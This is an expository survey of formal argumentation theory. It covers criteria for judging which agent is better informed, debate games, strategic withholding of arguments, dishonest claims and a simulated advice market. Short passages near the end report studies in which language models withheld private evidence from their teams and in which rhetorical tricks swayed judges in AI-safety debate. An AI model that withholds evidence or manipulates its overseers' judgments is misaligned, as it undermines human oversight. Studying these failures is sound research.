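- A: Hortis is about to go bankrupt, because it has invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities.
- B: The state will save Hortis, because the finance minister has promised to.
- C: The state cannot save Hortis, because it does not have enough money.

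Argument B attacks argument A, and argument C attacks B. Alex knows only A, Charles knows A and B, and Bob knows all three. Alex and Bob expect a bankruptcy, and Charles expects a rescue. In standard epistemic logic one either knows that the bank will fail or doesn't, so there is no difference between Alex and Bob. But Bob knows more of the relevant facts and can answer somebody who mentions the minister's promise.

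### The pooled-status criterion

In 2015 Caminada and Sakama restated the test in terms of an argument's status, the set of labels one could reasonably give it. Write S(X) for the status of A in X's framework, and S(X+Y) for its status in the pooled framework of X and Y. Then X is at least as informed as Y about A if both know A and one of these conditions holds:

- They disagree, and pooling supports X: S(X) ≠ S(Y) and S(X+Y) = S(X).
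- They agree, and X keeps the shared verdict with everyone with whom Y keeps it: S(X) = S(Y), and for every agent Z in the group, if S(Y+Z) = S(Y), then S(X+Z) = S(X).

The second condition is meant for pairs like the climate expert and the newspaper reader who shares the expert's opinion.

Charles and Alex disagree about Hortis, a bank near bankruptcy. Their pooled arguments are A and B. Nothing attacks B, so B is in, and A is out because B attacks it. This was Charles's verdict, so he ranks as better informed than Alex.

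Bob and Charles also disagree. Together they have all three arguments, so C is in, B is out and A is in. Bob was right about that, so he ranks above Charles.

Bob and Alex reach the same verdict, so we have to compare what happens when each of them pools his arguments with Charles's. Alex and Charles can no longer support that verdict, because neither has a reply to the minister's promise. Bob and Charles still can, because Bob knows that the state can't pay. Bob therefore ranks above Alex.

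This ranks Charles as better informed than Alex, even though, judging by these three arguments, Alex is right about the bank and Charles is wrong. Staab and Caminada admit that this is controversial. They compare Charles to Newton, who was better informed than his predecessors even though more advanced theories later attacked his work. The comparison shows that someone who is later refuted can still have been better informed than his predecessors, but it differs from the case of Charles and Alex because Newton's predecessors were not right where he was wrong. A closer parallel is a sixteenth-century astronomer who rejected the idea that the earth moves because nobody could see the stars shift over the year. They do shift, but far too little for anyone to see at the time. The astronomer was wrong, but still better informed than someone who believed that the earth moves and had never heard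 the objection.

Pooling sometimes supports neither side. Suppose one person has seen a cabinet memo that promises a rescue, another has seen a memo that rules it out, and each memo's author calls the other memo a forgery. The first person expects a rescue and the second expects a bankruptcy. When they pool their arguments, the memos attack each other, and A can be in, out or undecided. Neither person held that view before pooling, so the criterion leaves them unranked, which seems right.

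### Losing a verdict by knowing more

The trouble starts when two people agree. Add a fourth argument:

- D: The state can afford a rescue, because an international lender has offered it a loan.

D attacks C. Petra knows A, C and D but has never heard of the minister's promise, so nothing she knows attacks A, and she too expects a bankruptcy.

If Alex pools arguments with Petra, they have A, C and D. D is in and C is out, but A has no attacker, so Alex keeps the verdict. If Bob pools arguments with Petra, they have all four. D is in, so C is out, so B is in, so A is out, and Bob loses the verdict.

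The criterion therefore implies that Bob is not at least as informed as Alex, even though he knows everything Alex knows. This violates the inclusion condition. Bob fails the criterion only because he brings up the minister's promise. Alex and Petra still expect a bankruptcy because neither has heard of the promise.

The example also refutes Staab and Caminada's remark in the 2009 report that if X's framework contains Y's, it "naturally" follows that X is at least as informed as Y about every argument Y has. This does not follow from their own definition, which is more exposed to the problem than the later one because Z ranges over every possible framework, not just those of people in the group. A framework like Petra's therefore counts even if nobody holds it, so Bob fails to outrank Alex in the example that was meant to show that he does.

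In the 2015 version Z has to be somebody in the group. That saves the verdict on Bob and Alex as long as nobody like Petra is around, but it makes their ranking depend on the company:

| Who else is in the group | Alex and Bob |
|---|---|
| nobody | equally informed |
| Charles | Bob ranks above Alex |
| Petra | Alex ranks above Bob |
| Charles and Petra | neither ranks above the other |

Alex and Bob know the same things in all four rows, so it is hard to accept that Bob becomes less informed than Alex because Petra replaces Charles in the room.

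### A lead that does not carry over

Caminada and Sakama show that transitivity fails as well. Their example needs a fifth argument:

- E: There will be no loan, because the lender's board has rejected it.

E attacks D, so the arguments now form the chain E → D → C → B → A. Charles and Bob know what they knew before. Nadia knows A, B, C and D. Omar has followed only the lender's affairs and knows A, D and E.

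| Whose arguments | E | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | – | – | – | in | out |
| Bob | – | – | in | out | in |
| Nadia | – | in | out | in | out |
| Omar | in | out | – | – | in |
| Charles and Omar | in | out | – | in | out |
| Nadia and Omar | in | out | in | out | in |

Bob ranks above Charles, as before. Nadia ranks above Bob because they disagree and she already has all his arguments, so pooling their arguments doesn't change her verdict. If the relation were transitive, Nadia would be at least as informed as Charles.

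Nadia and Charles agree that A is out, so we compare whether each keeps that verdict after pooling arguments with the others. Charles keeps it with Omar, because neither of them knows that the state is short of money, so the minister's promise stands. Nadia knows about the shortage but discounted it only because of the loan. Omar tells her that there is no loan, so she loses the verdict, which means she isn't at least as informed as Charles. He isn't at least as informed as she is either, because she keeps the verdict with Bob and he does not.

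A client who has learned that Bob beats Charles and that Nadia beats Bob therefore still can't rule out Charles. The example also violates the inclusion condition, for the same reason as before, since Nadia knows everything that Charles knows. Knowing an extra argument can put a reasoner at a disadvantage when a third person knows how to attack it.

### Two repairs and a circle

Both failures come from the rule for people who agree. Caminada and Sakama consider two ways of changing that rule.

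Dropping the rule and ranking only people who disagree would make the inclusion condition fail again. Bob and Alex agree, so Bob would no longer be at least as informed as Alex. Reflexivity would also fail, since everybody agrees with themselves.

One could instead treat any two people who agree as equally informed. This satisfies inclusion but violates transitivity. Alex and Bob agree, so they would be equally informed. Charles still ranks above Alex, because the two disagree and pooling supports Charles. By transitivity, Charles would then be at least as informed as Bob. But Charles and Bob disagree and pooling supports Bob, so Bob must rank above Charles.

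Caminada and Sakama conclude that there seems to be no easy way to patch the definition. In fact no rule for people who agree can make it transitive, as long as pooling decides between people who disagree. To see this, leave the loan aside and suppose that there is a second hope for the bank:

- F: Hortis will survive, because a foreign bank is about to buy it.
- G: The sale will not go through, because the regulator has blocked it.

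F attacks A, and G attacks F. Four people each know A and one other argument. Rosa knows that the state has no money (C), Charles knows of the minister's promise (B), Sven knows that the regulator has blocked a sale (G), and Tilda knows of the foreign buyer (F). Rosa and Sven expect a bankruptcy, but Charles and Tilda do not.

- Rosa ranks above Charles, because she has a reply to the promise.
- Charles ranks above Sven, who has no reply to the promise.
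- Sven ranks above Tilda, because he has a reply to the sale.
- Tilda ranks above Rosa, who has no reply to the sale.

The two people in each line disagree, so the rule for people who agree never applies. The four therefore form a circle like that of Ruiz, Shah and Tan, in which every adviser has a better informed rival.

The doubtful steps are those from Charles to Sven and from Tilda to Rosa. Charles ranks above Sven because Sven's information happens to concern the other rescue. The stricter comparison from the news channel example, which gives people credit for arguments they know or can decisively answer, still ranks Rosa above Charles and Sven above Tilda. It leaves the other two pairs unranked, because each person in the pair knows something relevant that the other cannot answer. This breaks the circle, but it requires the universal framework and makes fewer people comparable.

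### Disagreement about what attacks what

All these comparisons assume that people who know the same two arguments agree on whether one attacks the other. Mailly (2016), in *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision*, describes three people who disagree about this. They have all heard the same three claims. According to Wikileaks, the US army has a secret plan to retreat from Afghanistan. The New York Times reports that the Wikileaks documents are fake. Noam Chomsky holds that nobody can trust the media on military issues.

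One person trusts Chomsky most and counts Wikileaks among the media, and so rejects the story about the plan. A second also trusts Chomsky but doesn't count Wikileaks among the media, and so discounts the newspaper's report and accepts the story. The third thinks Chomsky is unreliable on this topic, believes the newspaper and rejects the story. Pooling their arguments doesn't change anyone's conclusion, because all three people already have the same arguments.

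Mailly points out that they would end up with a single framework if they also turned their background beliefs into arguments and shared those. In practice, people leave much of an argument unsaid, and the listener has to supply the rest. For example, the state's lack of money is a good objection to Charles's argument about the minister's promise if the listener fills in "and the state has the money", but not if the listener fills in "and the law obliges the state to borrow whatever it needs".

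Some disagreements would remain even if people shared everything they knew, because they are about values rather than facts. Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, model people who attach a value to each argument and ignore an attack if they prefer the value of the attacked argument to that of its attacker. In their example, a and b attack each other, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Three people know all four arguments but have different preferences, so the first accepts a and d, the second accepts b and d, and the third accepts a, c and d. The pooled-status criterion can't rank these people until somebody decides whose preferences determine which attacks count.

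Counting every attack that anyone recognises is a poor way to pool arguments. *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* (Coste-Marquis, Devred et al., 2007) gives the example of a thousand people who all know the arguments e and f, only one of whom thinks that f attacks e. If we combine all their lists of attacks, as Staab and Caminada did in 2009, the pooled framework includes this attack even though the other 999 people reject it.

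Coste-Marquis and colleagues therefore distinguish between thinking that there is no attack and not knowing whether there is one. They then look for the frameworks closest to everyone's views, for example by counting how many attacks one would have to add or delete to match each person. Leaving out the contested attack requires one such change and keeping it requires 999, so the method leaves it out. This is a fair way to find a group's position, but it doesn't reliably show who is better informed, because the one dissenter may be the only person who understands why f is an objection to e. To find out whether that is so, we would already have to know who is better informed.

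### Verdicts that further arguments can overturn

Pooling two people's arguments shows only which verdict those arguments support together. Charles's verdict prevails over Alex's, Bob's over Charles's, and Nadia's over Bob's, but Omar's news then restores Alex's original verdict. Bob and Petra agree before they talk, then discover that their combined information supports the opposite verdict.

Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, define when a verdict is safe from this. They assume a universe of arguments, like the universal framework. A person's framework is stable with respect to an argument if no combination of further arguments from the universe would change whether the person accepts it. If the universe consists of the five arguments in the chain about Hortis, the verdicts of Alex, Charles, Bob and Nadia are all unstable, since each of them could hear an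 argument that reverses their verdict.

Stability gives the right answer in the news channel example. Gina's verdict on Obama is stable because the only argument she has not heard is the presenter's claim, which she can already answer. Hugo's verdict is unstable because the studies of the channel would overturn it. Two people with stable verdicts can never disagree, since both verdicts must match the one that the whole universe of arguments supports. But stability cannot be used to compare two people whose verdicts are both unstable, such as Bob and Charles, and on hard questions nearly everyone's verdict will be unstable.

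Checking stability also requires a list of the arguments that might still turn up, which exists in some narrow fields. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* describes a system for reporting online trade fraud that hundreds of people have used every day since September 2019. Checking for stability spares users unnecessary questions. Before a verdict is stable, the same kind of analysis shows which open points could still affect it.

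Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, apply this to whole sets of arguments. They also identify the points that one must settle to reach any stable answer. Neither of Bob's open points is one of these. If he finds out that nobody has offered the state a loan, he need not ask about the lender's board, and if he learns that the board has rejected any loan, he need not ask about the offer. But Bob can only plan his inquiries like this if he already suspects there might be a loan, and nobody can list in advance everything that might affect a pension fund over thirty years.

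### Getting hold of the arguments

Like the upstream criterion, pooling requires access to both agents' frameworks. When the two agents agree, it also requires access to everyone else's in the group. Mailly doubts that people will ever share everything, partly because communication takes effort and partly because they may have strategic reasons to withhold information.

If Bob wants to keep his verdict when he meets Petra, he should not mention the minister's promise. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) gives a similar example, in which a player who announces every private argument can no longer prove the thesis.

 

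People also hold back arguments without any such motive, because an argument can look unimportant to the person who has it. Omar, for example, would expect a bankruptcy even without his news about the lender's board. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of language models. The models shared their private evidence selectively, which left their teams short of decisive evidence. They withheld least when each private clue ruled out one of the options, and more when a clue gave only weak grounds for disagreeing with the rest of the team.

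Suppose the pension fund's trustees had complete lists of arguments from both consultants and could tell which arguments attack which. They would have little need to know which consultant was better informed about the fund, because they could adopt the pooled verdict. Knowing who was better informed would help them only in deciding whom to ask next time. But the arguments are what the consultants sell, so neither is likely to hand over a full list before being hired. The consultants may be more willing to argue with each other while the trustees listen.

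## Winning a debate in the case of two analysts with private arguments

Two analysts, Lena and Marek, disagree about whether a shipyard will make a profit this year. An investor who knows nothing about shipbuilding listens to them argue. Seven arguments bear on the question, and each one after the first attacks the one before it:

- A: The shipyard will make a profit this year, because its order book is full.
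- B: The order book is misleading, because the navy has cancelled two ships.
- C: The cancellation will do no harm, because the navy owes a large fee for it.
- D: No fee from the navy will arrive this year, because it contests every such fee in court.
- E: A court case does not delay a fee, because the law makes customers pay first and argue afterwards.
- F: That law is no help, because it exempts military contracts.
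- G: Military contracts are no longer exempt from anything, because parliament abolished their privileges in the spring.

The investor cannot inspect what either analyst knows, but can see which one can no longer answer the other's arguments. Goldman treated the ability to rebut a rival as an inconclusive sign of expertise. Caminada and Sakama consider defining the better informed of two people who disagree as the one who can win the debate.

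### The rules of the game

The rules of the debate come from *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, by Modgil and Caminada. A proponent puts forward an argument, and an opponent attacks it with another. They take turns attacking each other's last argument until one of them has no reply. That player loses this line of argument but may go back to an earlier move and try a different reply. The proponent has a winning strategy if there is at least one good reply to every attack the opponent could make. This matches the rules for the labels *in* and *out*.

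The players also need a rule about repetition. Suppose the proponent puts forward one weather service's dry forecast, and the opponent replies with another service's wet one. The two forecasts attack each other, so the players could repeat them forever. In the strict version, the proponent may not repeat an argument within the same line and therefore loses, which is right if the question is whether one *has to* accept the dry forecast. In the lenient version, the opponent may not repeat an argument, but the proponent may, as long as the proponent's own arguments do not attack each other. The proponent then wins, which is right if the question is whether one *can* reasonably accept the dry forecast. Modgil and Caminada state that the proponent can always win the strict game exactly when the grounded labelling labels the argument "in", and the lenient game exactly when at least one complete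 labelling does.

Both results assume that the players draw on the same framework. In Caminada and Sakama's version, each player instead starts with a private framework and adds whatever the other player says. A player who hears a new argument immediately sees which of their own arguments attack it. But a player can still lose because they lack an argument that the other player has but does not mention, so the winner's verdict may not be the one the players' combined arguments support.

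### The debate criterion

X is at least as informed as Y about A if both know A and one of these conditions holds:

- They disagree about A, and X can win the debate against Y.
- They agree about A, and X can beat every third person who disagrees with them and whom Y can beat.

This ranks Gina and Hugo correctly. Gina has not heard Hugo's point about the presenter who denies that Obama was born in the United States, but she can answer it immediately using the studies of the channel, and he has no reply.

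This test also gives the right answer for Ann and Ben if they play the strict game, which forbids repeating an argument. Ann thinks one has to accept that Nixon was a pacifist, and Ben thinks one doesn't. Ann argues that Nixon was a Quaker, Ben replies that he was a Republican, and Ann could only repeat herself. The lenient game would allow her to do that, and she would win even though Ben knows everything she knows.

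The criterion satisfies the inclusion condition, which the pooled-status criterion violates. Suppose X knows everything Y knows. If they disagree, Y cannot surprise X, because X has already taken all of Y's arguments into account. If they agree, X can make the same moves as Y and so beat anyone Y can beat.

Debating differs from pooling in the case of Nadia, who knows everything Charles knows about the bank Hortis. When she pooled her arguments with Omar's, she lost her verdict because she had to bring up the state's lack of money. In a debate, she doesn't have to mention it. Omar predicts a bankruptcy, Nadia cites the minister's promise, and Omar has no reply.

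However, to make the same moves as Y, X may have to use an argument that X knows is defeated. Rosa expects a bankruptcy and knows that the state has no money. Petra knows this too, and also that a lender has offered the state a loan. Rosa can beat Charles, because she can answer the minister's promise. When Petra debates with Charles, she hears of the promise for the first time and realises that the loan would allow the state to keep it. If she is honest, she gives up. Petra then fails to beat Charles, although she knows everything Rosa knows. The criterion therefore meets the inclusion condition only if it counts debates that people could win dishonestly. Caminada and Sakama's proof does count them, since it depends only on which moves an agent can make.

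The great attraction for an outside assessor is that nobody has to inspect the agents' private frameworks. Caminada and Sakama point out that examining the discussion is enough. This is a little optimistic. The investor has to recognise whether a reply answers the argument before it, which can take some knowledge of the subject. The criterion also depends on who *can* win, which a single debate does not establish. Testing every line of debate could take very long, since an opponent with two objections to each of the proponent's arguments already produces 1,024 lines in ten rounds. *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* omits a detailed treatment of tree-shaped games like this one because they can grow exponentially. And if the two analysts agree, the investor has to find other people for them to debate.

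### An objection that only the winner knows

Lena knows A, B, C and G. She has read that parliament abolished the privileges of military contracts, but has never heard of the law about paying first. Marek knows everything from A to F and has missed the news from parliament.

| Whose arguments | G | F | E | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | in | – | – | – | in | out | in |
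| Marek | – | in | out | in | out | in | out |
| Both together | in | out | in | out | in | out | in |

Lena expects a profit and Marek does not. Their pooled arguments support Lena, so she is better informed by the pooled-status criterion, but she loses the debate. She mentions the full order book, and Marek responds with the cancelled ships. She then mentions the fee, and Marek responds with the navy's habit of going to court. Lena could answer this only with the law about paying first, which she doesn't know.

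Marek knows about the law but thinks the exemption makes it irrelevant, so he has no reason to bring it up, and he wins without hiding anything he considers important. If he had been more thorough and explained why he thought the law didn't help, Lena would have told him that the exemption was gone, and he would have lost.

Caminada and Sakama construct this case from the news channel case by replacing Hugo's last argument with a chain of three. Under most theories of argumentation, the replacement changes nothing, because an argument whose only attacker is defeated is as good as one with no attacker. But it matters in a debate, because the loser can answer only what somebody has said. The investor could avoid this problem by asking each analyst for the best objection to their own last point and their answer to it. Marek would then mention the law and its exemption, and Lena could reply.

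### A winner who stops believing the claim

That question works only if the analysts answer it honestly. Suppose two other analysts, Vera and Paul, discuss the same shipyard. Vera knows A, B and D, so she expects no profit. Paul knows A, B, C, E and F, and expects a profit.

Paul starts with the order book, and Vera replies that the navy has cancelled two ships. Paul mentions the cancellation fee, which Vera didn't know about. She replies that the navy contests every such fee in court, which Paul didn't know. He now knows all the arguments from A to F and can work out that the shipyard will not make a profit, because the law about paying first exempts military contracts. He cites the law anyway and keeps quiet about the exemption. Vera has never heard of the exemption, so Paul wins.

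By the end they have swapped positions. Vera now expects a profit, because she knows about the law but not the exemption. Paul no longer expects one. An investor who sees Vera concede will assume there will be a profit, although the two analysts' combined arguments support the view that there won't be, which Vera held at the start and Paul holds now.

Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, would call this deception, which means giving someone correct information that will probably lead them to a false conclusion. The law exists and does require customers to pay first. This kind of deception depends on defeasible reasoning. Someone who reasons only by deduction will miss some conclusions if a premise is withheld, but a defeasible reasoner may draw a false one. If Paul said outright that the fee would arrive this year, he would be lying, because his own arguments now defeat that claim.

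The debate was meant to measure what Paul and Vera knew beforehand, but it also taught them things, which helps the criterion a little in this case. Vera learned of the fee and the law, and Paul learned that the navy contests every fee, the only argument she had and he lacked. Paul now knows everything Vera knows and one thing more, so by the inclusion condition he is at least as informed as she is. A client who hires him after the debate gets the better informed analyst, but can't rely much on what he says.

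### Tournaments with no best player

The debate criterion is not transitive. Caminada and Sakama's counterexample has the same structure as the case of the bank that might be saved by the minister's promise or by a foreign buyer. Everyone knows the basic argument that the bank will fail. Bob also knows about the promise and that the state lacks money. Beyond the basic argument, Charles knows only about the promise, Sven only that the regulator has blocked a sale, and Tilda only about the buyer.

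Bob beats Charles because he can answer the argument about the promise. Charles beats Sven, who can't answer it. If the relation were transitive, Bob would be at least as informed as Sven. Bob and Sven both expect the bank to fail, so we have to compare them by whom they can beat. Sven beats Tilda because he can answer her point about the buyer, but Bob loses to her because he has never heard of the regulator's decision. Bob is therefore not at least as informed as Sven, so the relation is not transitive.

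The circle of Rosa, Charles, Sven and Tilda also remains when they debate instead of pooling, since each beats the next and Tilda beats Rosa. Suppose the pension fund's trustees hold a knock-out tournament for these four. Both finalists will expect the bank to fail if Rosa meets Charles and Sven meets Tilda, but to survive if Charles meets Sven and Tilda meets Rosa. The trustees' opinion of the bank would therefore depend on the draw.

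### Three criteria compared

Caminada and Sakama prove that the upstream, pooled-status and debate criteria are independent, meaning that a lead under one never guarantees a lead under another. Two pairs of people are enough to show this. Hugo leads Gina under the upstream criterion, but she leads him under the other two. Lena leads Marek under the pooled-status criterion, but he leads her under the debate criterion.

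| Criterion | Inclusion | Reflexivity | Transitivity | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | yes | yes | yes | both agents' frameworks |
| Pooled status | no | yes | no | both agents' frameworks, and those of everyone else in the group if the two agree |
| Debate | yes | yes | no | the discussion, and further debates with third parties if the two agree |

The upstream criterion has the best formal properties, but it ranks Hugo above Gina. An outsider could apply only the debate criterion of the three, so it matters a good deal how often debate winners are better informed in practice.

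*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has coincided with higher or lower productivity. An economist with many more historical examples has more flexibility in answering, but must also choose which ones to use.

### Choosing what to reveal

Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, study debates in which each side chooses what to disclose in order to win. They describe such games as less about discovering a joint truth than about imposing a view on an opponent. In one of their examples, a murder suspect says that there is no evidence, and an accuser replies that the suspect's identity card turned up near the scene. The suspect says that somebody had stolen the card. The accuser points out that nobody else was near the scene, and the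 suspect claims to have been at facility A. But nobody can enter facility A without an identity card, so this alibi undermines the claim that the card was stolen.

The suspect presumably knows more about their own movements than the accuser does, but the accuser wins with a piece of information that the suspect supplied. Someone who judged by the result would wrongly conclude that the accuser was better informed.

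Saying as little as possible doesn't always work either. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, an earlier paper by Governatori and four colleagues, gives a pair of abstract examples that we can make concrete. An analyst wants to show that a company will pay a dividend. She can argue that its profits are up. She can also argue that it has sold a factory, that the sale left it with spare cash, and that companies pay out spare cash. Her opponent knows that this company would use spare cash to repay a loan early, and that the loan agreement forbids dividends in a year of early repayment. If she mentions only the profits, her opponent can't show that there is any spare cash, and she wins. If she adds the argument about the factory, her opponent can use the spare cash to argue that the loan agreement will forbid a dividend, and she loses.

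In the other example, the opponent already has a reason to think there is spare cash and can use that reason to argue against the dividend. The analyst knows that the factory sale left the company short of money. She loses if she mentions only the profits, but wins if she says everything she knows.

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* proves that it is NP-complete to choose which of one's private rules to reveal so that one's conclusion follows from everything disclosed so far. A simple rule of thumb is therefore unlikely to settle the choice. A computer can quickly check whether a given selection succeeds, but thirty private rules allow more than a billion selections, and nobody knows a method that finds a successful one in polynomial time in every case. The problem is this hard even though the logic itself is easy and only the current move is considered, not what the opponent might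 say next.

These results concern the worst case, and most real debates are small enough for a practised speaker to manage. But they show that having good arguments and choosing the right ones are separate abilities. A debate tests both at once, and the investor sees only who wins.

The investor also cannot see arguments that a debater leaves out on purpose. Governatori and colleagues consider what would happen if the suspect had bribed the accuser's representative to withhold the claim that nobody else was near the scene. The suspect would then have had no reason to mention facility A, and the lie about the card would have gone unnoticed. They call this kind of corruption collusion and suggest standards and audits to limit it. Two consultants who expect to meet again in front of other clients could withhold arguments against each other without any bribe.

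### Arguments the speaker does not believe

Paul cited a real law, but debaters can also make things up. *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) models players who use false or inaccurate arguments to win, and *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama, 2013) gives the example of a trial. The prosecutor says the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that there is no evidence, the prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was too dark to see. The prosecutor has no honest reply, but he can still say that the witness saw the suspect by the light of the victim's apartment, although he knows the light was broken.

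Sakama sorts claims by how they relate to what the speaker believes:

- A credible claim is one the speaker believes for the reason given.
- A misleading claim is one the speaker believes, but for a different reason.
- An "incredible" claim follows on some reasonable views of the speaker's information but not on all of them, as when Ben says that Nixon was a pacifist.
- An incorrect claim follows on none of these views, but does not contradict the speaker's beliefs.
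- A false claim contradicts them.

The prosecutor's claim that it wasn't dark is incorrect in this sense. He has no good reason to believe it, but nothing he believed before the defence spoke rules it out. Sakama advises that a player who wants to win should prefer credible claims, then incredible, incorrect and false ones, in that order. Misleading claims are pointless, because a speaker who believes the conclusion can give the real reason for it.

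Sakama shows that players whose rules contain no exceptions never make dishonest claims, because they believe whatever they can argue for. Sakama also shows that an honest player who has all the opponent's information and more always wins, and so has no need to lie. But when two experts have each made an observation of their own, neither has all of the other's information. The same was true of Lena and Marek, and of Vera and Paul.

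The investor might at least be able to catch a dishonest debater by checking whether the debater's own arguments conflict. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) discusses an earlier test of this kind. It flags a speaker who has endorsed two arguments linked by a chain of an odd number of attacks, if every argument in the chain was also that speaker's.

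The test has been tried on the party game Mafia, in which civilians try to work out which player is the killer. If an honest civilian accuses one player, hears more, and then accuses another, the test flags the civilian as deceptive because the accusations conflict. It doesn't flag the killer, who pretends to be a detective and never contradicts this in public. It wouldn't flag Paul either, since the order book, the fee and the law about paying first all support the same side.

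### What listeners pick up

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ask how well a judge could possibly tell an expert from a quack. In their basic model, an unknown number lies between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert knows the number and the quack knows nothing about it. Each names a number and wants to be the one the judge chooses. The judge has a private hint about the unknown number that is off by at most e, where e is no greater than 1.

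In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack names a random number from the whole range. If only one of the two numbers is close enough to the hint to be possible, the judge picks the speaker who named it. If both are possible, the judge cannot tell who is who and picks the speaker with the more extreme number. This stops the quack from always choosing a safe number near the middle.

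The quack's number fits the hint with probability e − e²/3, in which case the judge has an even chance of choosing correctly. The judge therefore finds the expert with probability 1 − e/2 + e²/6. That is about 91 per cent if the hint is off by at most 0.2, and 67 per cent if it can be off by as much as 1. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no form of debate, however elaborate, would improve these odds. The result shows how much depends on what the judge already knows, but it does not show that rebuttals are useless, because the speakers can only make claims about the number and cannot offer reasons that the judge could check.

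People may do worse than this ideal judge. Hörner and Onuchic cite a 2023 experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues in which many subjects failed to identify the expert when they compared an expert's advice with a populist's.

Most recent experiments on debate come from research on supervising AI systems, and they measure whether judges reach the correct answer, not whether they pick the better informed debater. One of them still bears on the question, because its debaters were equally informed. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate between two language models about a detective story, and found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. (They kept only debates in which the tricks had already swayed at least one AI judge,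 so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.)

Debates can still help listeners answer the question itself. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing a right and a wrong answer defended in a debate than after hearing one adviser argue for an answer chosen at random. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also finds that debate helped human judges, and suggests that it helps most when it gives judges information they lack.

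*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies AI judges on coding and logic tasks where one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate helped when the critic was better at the task than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This was the case for three of the five model pairings. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, although in Caminada and Sakama's game the rebuttals decide who wins.

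This suggests that the trustees should spend less effort judging which consultant won the exchange and more checking what each one said. They can find out whether a law still contains an exemption, for example, even if they can't tell which consultant knows more about pensions.

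## Appearing informed in the case of consultants who sell advice

Checking what a consultant says takes time and some knowledge of the subject, so many clients choose by price and reputation instead. In 2009, Staab and Caminada ran a computer simulation of a market for advice to see what happens when all clients choose this way.

Caminada explains in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* that a financial adviser who earns a commission on each sale has a reason to mislead clients about particular products. Clients can remove that reason by paying an hourly fee, since the adviser then has no stake in what they buy. But the adviser can still earn the fee by seeming knowledgeable, which takes less effort than becoming knowledgeable.

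Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Caminada calls the likely result "bullshit", meaning claims made without knowing whether they are true. Unlike a liar, who wants listeners to believe something in particular, this adviser would be just as willing to say the opposite if it sounded equally well informed.

### One long chain of arguments

In the simulation, all knowledge about the subject forms a single chain of arguments, A1 ← A2 ← A3 and so on, in which each argument defeats the one before it. Suppose A1 is that a pension fund can pay its pensioners. A consultant says the fund can pay if the last argument they know in the chain is odd-numbered, and that it can't if the last one is even-numbered.

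At the start, everybody knows only A1. In each round, a fixed number of new arguments becomes available, and consultants can buy them for one unit of money each. They must buy the arguments in order, without skipping any, so a consultant with a longer chain knows everything that a consultant with a shorter one knows. The inclusion condition therefore ranks all the consultants, and the simulation avoids hard cases, such as when one consultant understands interest rates and another understands life expectancy.

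There are two kinds of consultant:

- Well-informed consultants buy every argument as soon as it becomes available.
- Ill-informed consultants wait until they meet a client who knows as much as they do, or more. They then buy just enough to be one argument ahead of that client.

Both kinds of consultant sell as little as they can at a time. Suppose a client knows the chain up to A4. A consultant whose chain ends at A9 supplies only A5, and one whose chain ends at A10 supplies A5 and A6. In both cases, the client reaches the consultant's verdict, and the consultant has more to sell next time. If the consultant turns out to know no more than the client, the client pays nothing.

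### Choosing by price and reputation

In every round each client picks a consultant at random, with a probability proportional to

α × cheapness + (1 − α) × reputation.

Cheapness and reputation both range from 0 to 1. The importance of price, α, ranges from 0, where clients care only about reputation, to 1, where they care only about price. Suppose there are two consultants, one with the best reputation and the highest price, and the other with the worst reputation and the lowest price. At α = 0.45, their scores are 0.55 and 0.45, so the disreputable one still gets 45 per cent of the clients.

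Consultants charge what they have spent on arguments divided by the number of paid consultations so far, plus a profit margin. No price can exceed two units, because a client never gets more than two arguments and could buy those directly.

Staab and Caminada made reputation as reliable as they could, to make it hard for ill-informed consultants to survive. The clients report honestly, share every experience and all add them up in the same way. Two systems turn these reports into a score without using the truth about the pension fund.

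- In the simple system, consultants gain a point whenever they know more than their client and lose one whenever they do not.
- In the hindsight system, clients assume that the latest advice they received is correct. They then give a point to every consultant who ever gave them the same verdict and take one from every consultant who gave them the opposite. A consultant who knows no more than the client loses a further point.

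### When ignorance pays

The simulated market had 1,024 clients and 128 consultants. Each run lasted 128 rounds, and Staab and Caminada averaged the profits over 256 runs for each setting. They varied the weight of price, the speed of new information, the profit margin (10 or 50 per cent) and the share of ill-informed consultants (10, 50 or 90 per cent).

Under the simple system, well-informed consultants always earned more when clients looked only at reputation. As price became more important to clients, the profits of the well-informed fell and those of the ill-informed generally rose. In most settings, the ill-informed eventually earned more. With half the consultants ill-informed, a 50 per cent margin and two new arguments a round, this happened at an α of about 0.45, where clients still gave reputation slightly more weight than price.

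With three or four new arguments per round and everything else unchanged, the well-informed consultants earned more at every α. Their lead was wide with three arguments per round and smaller with four.

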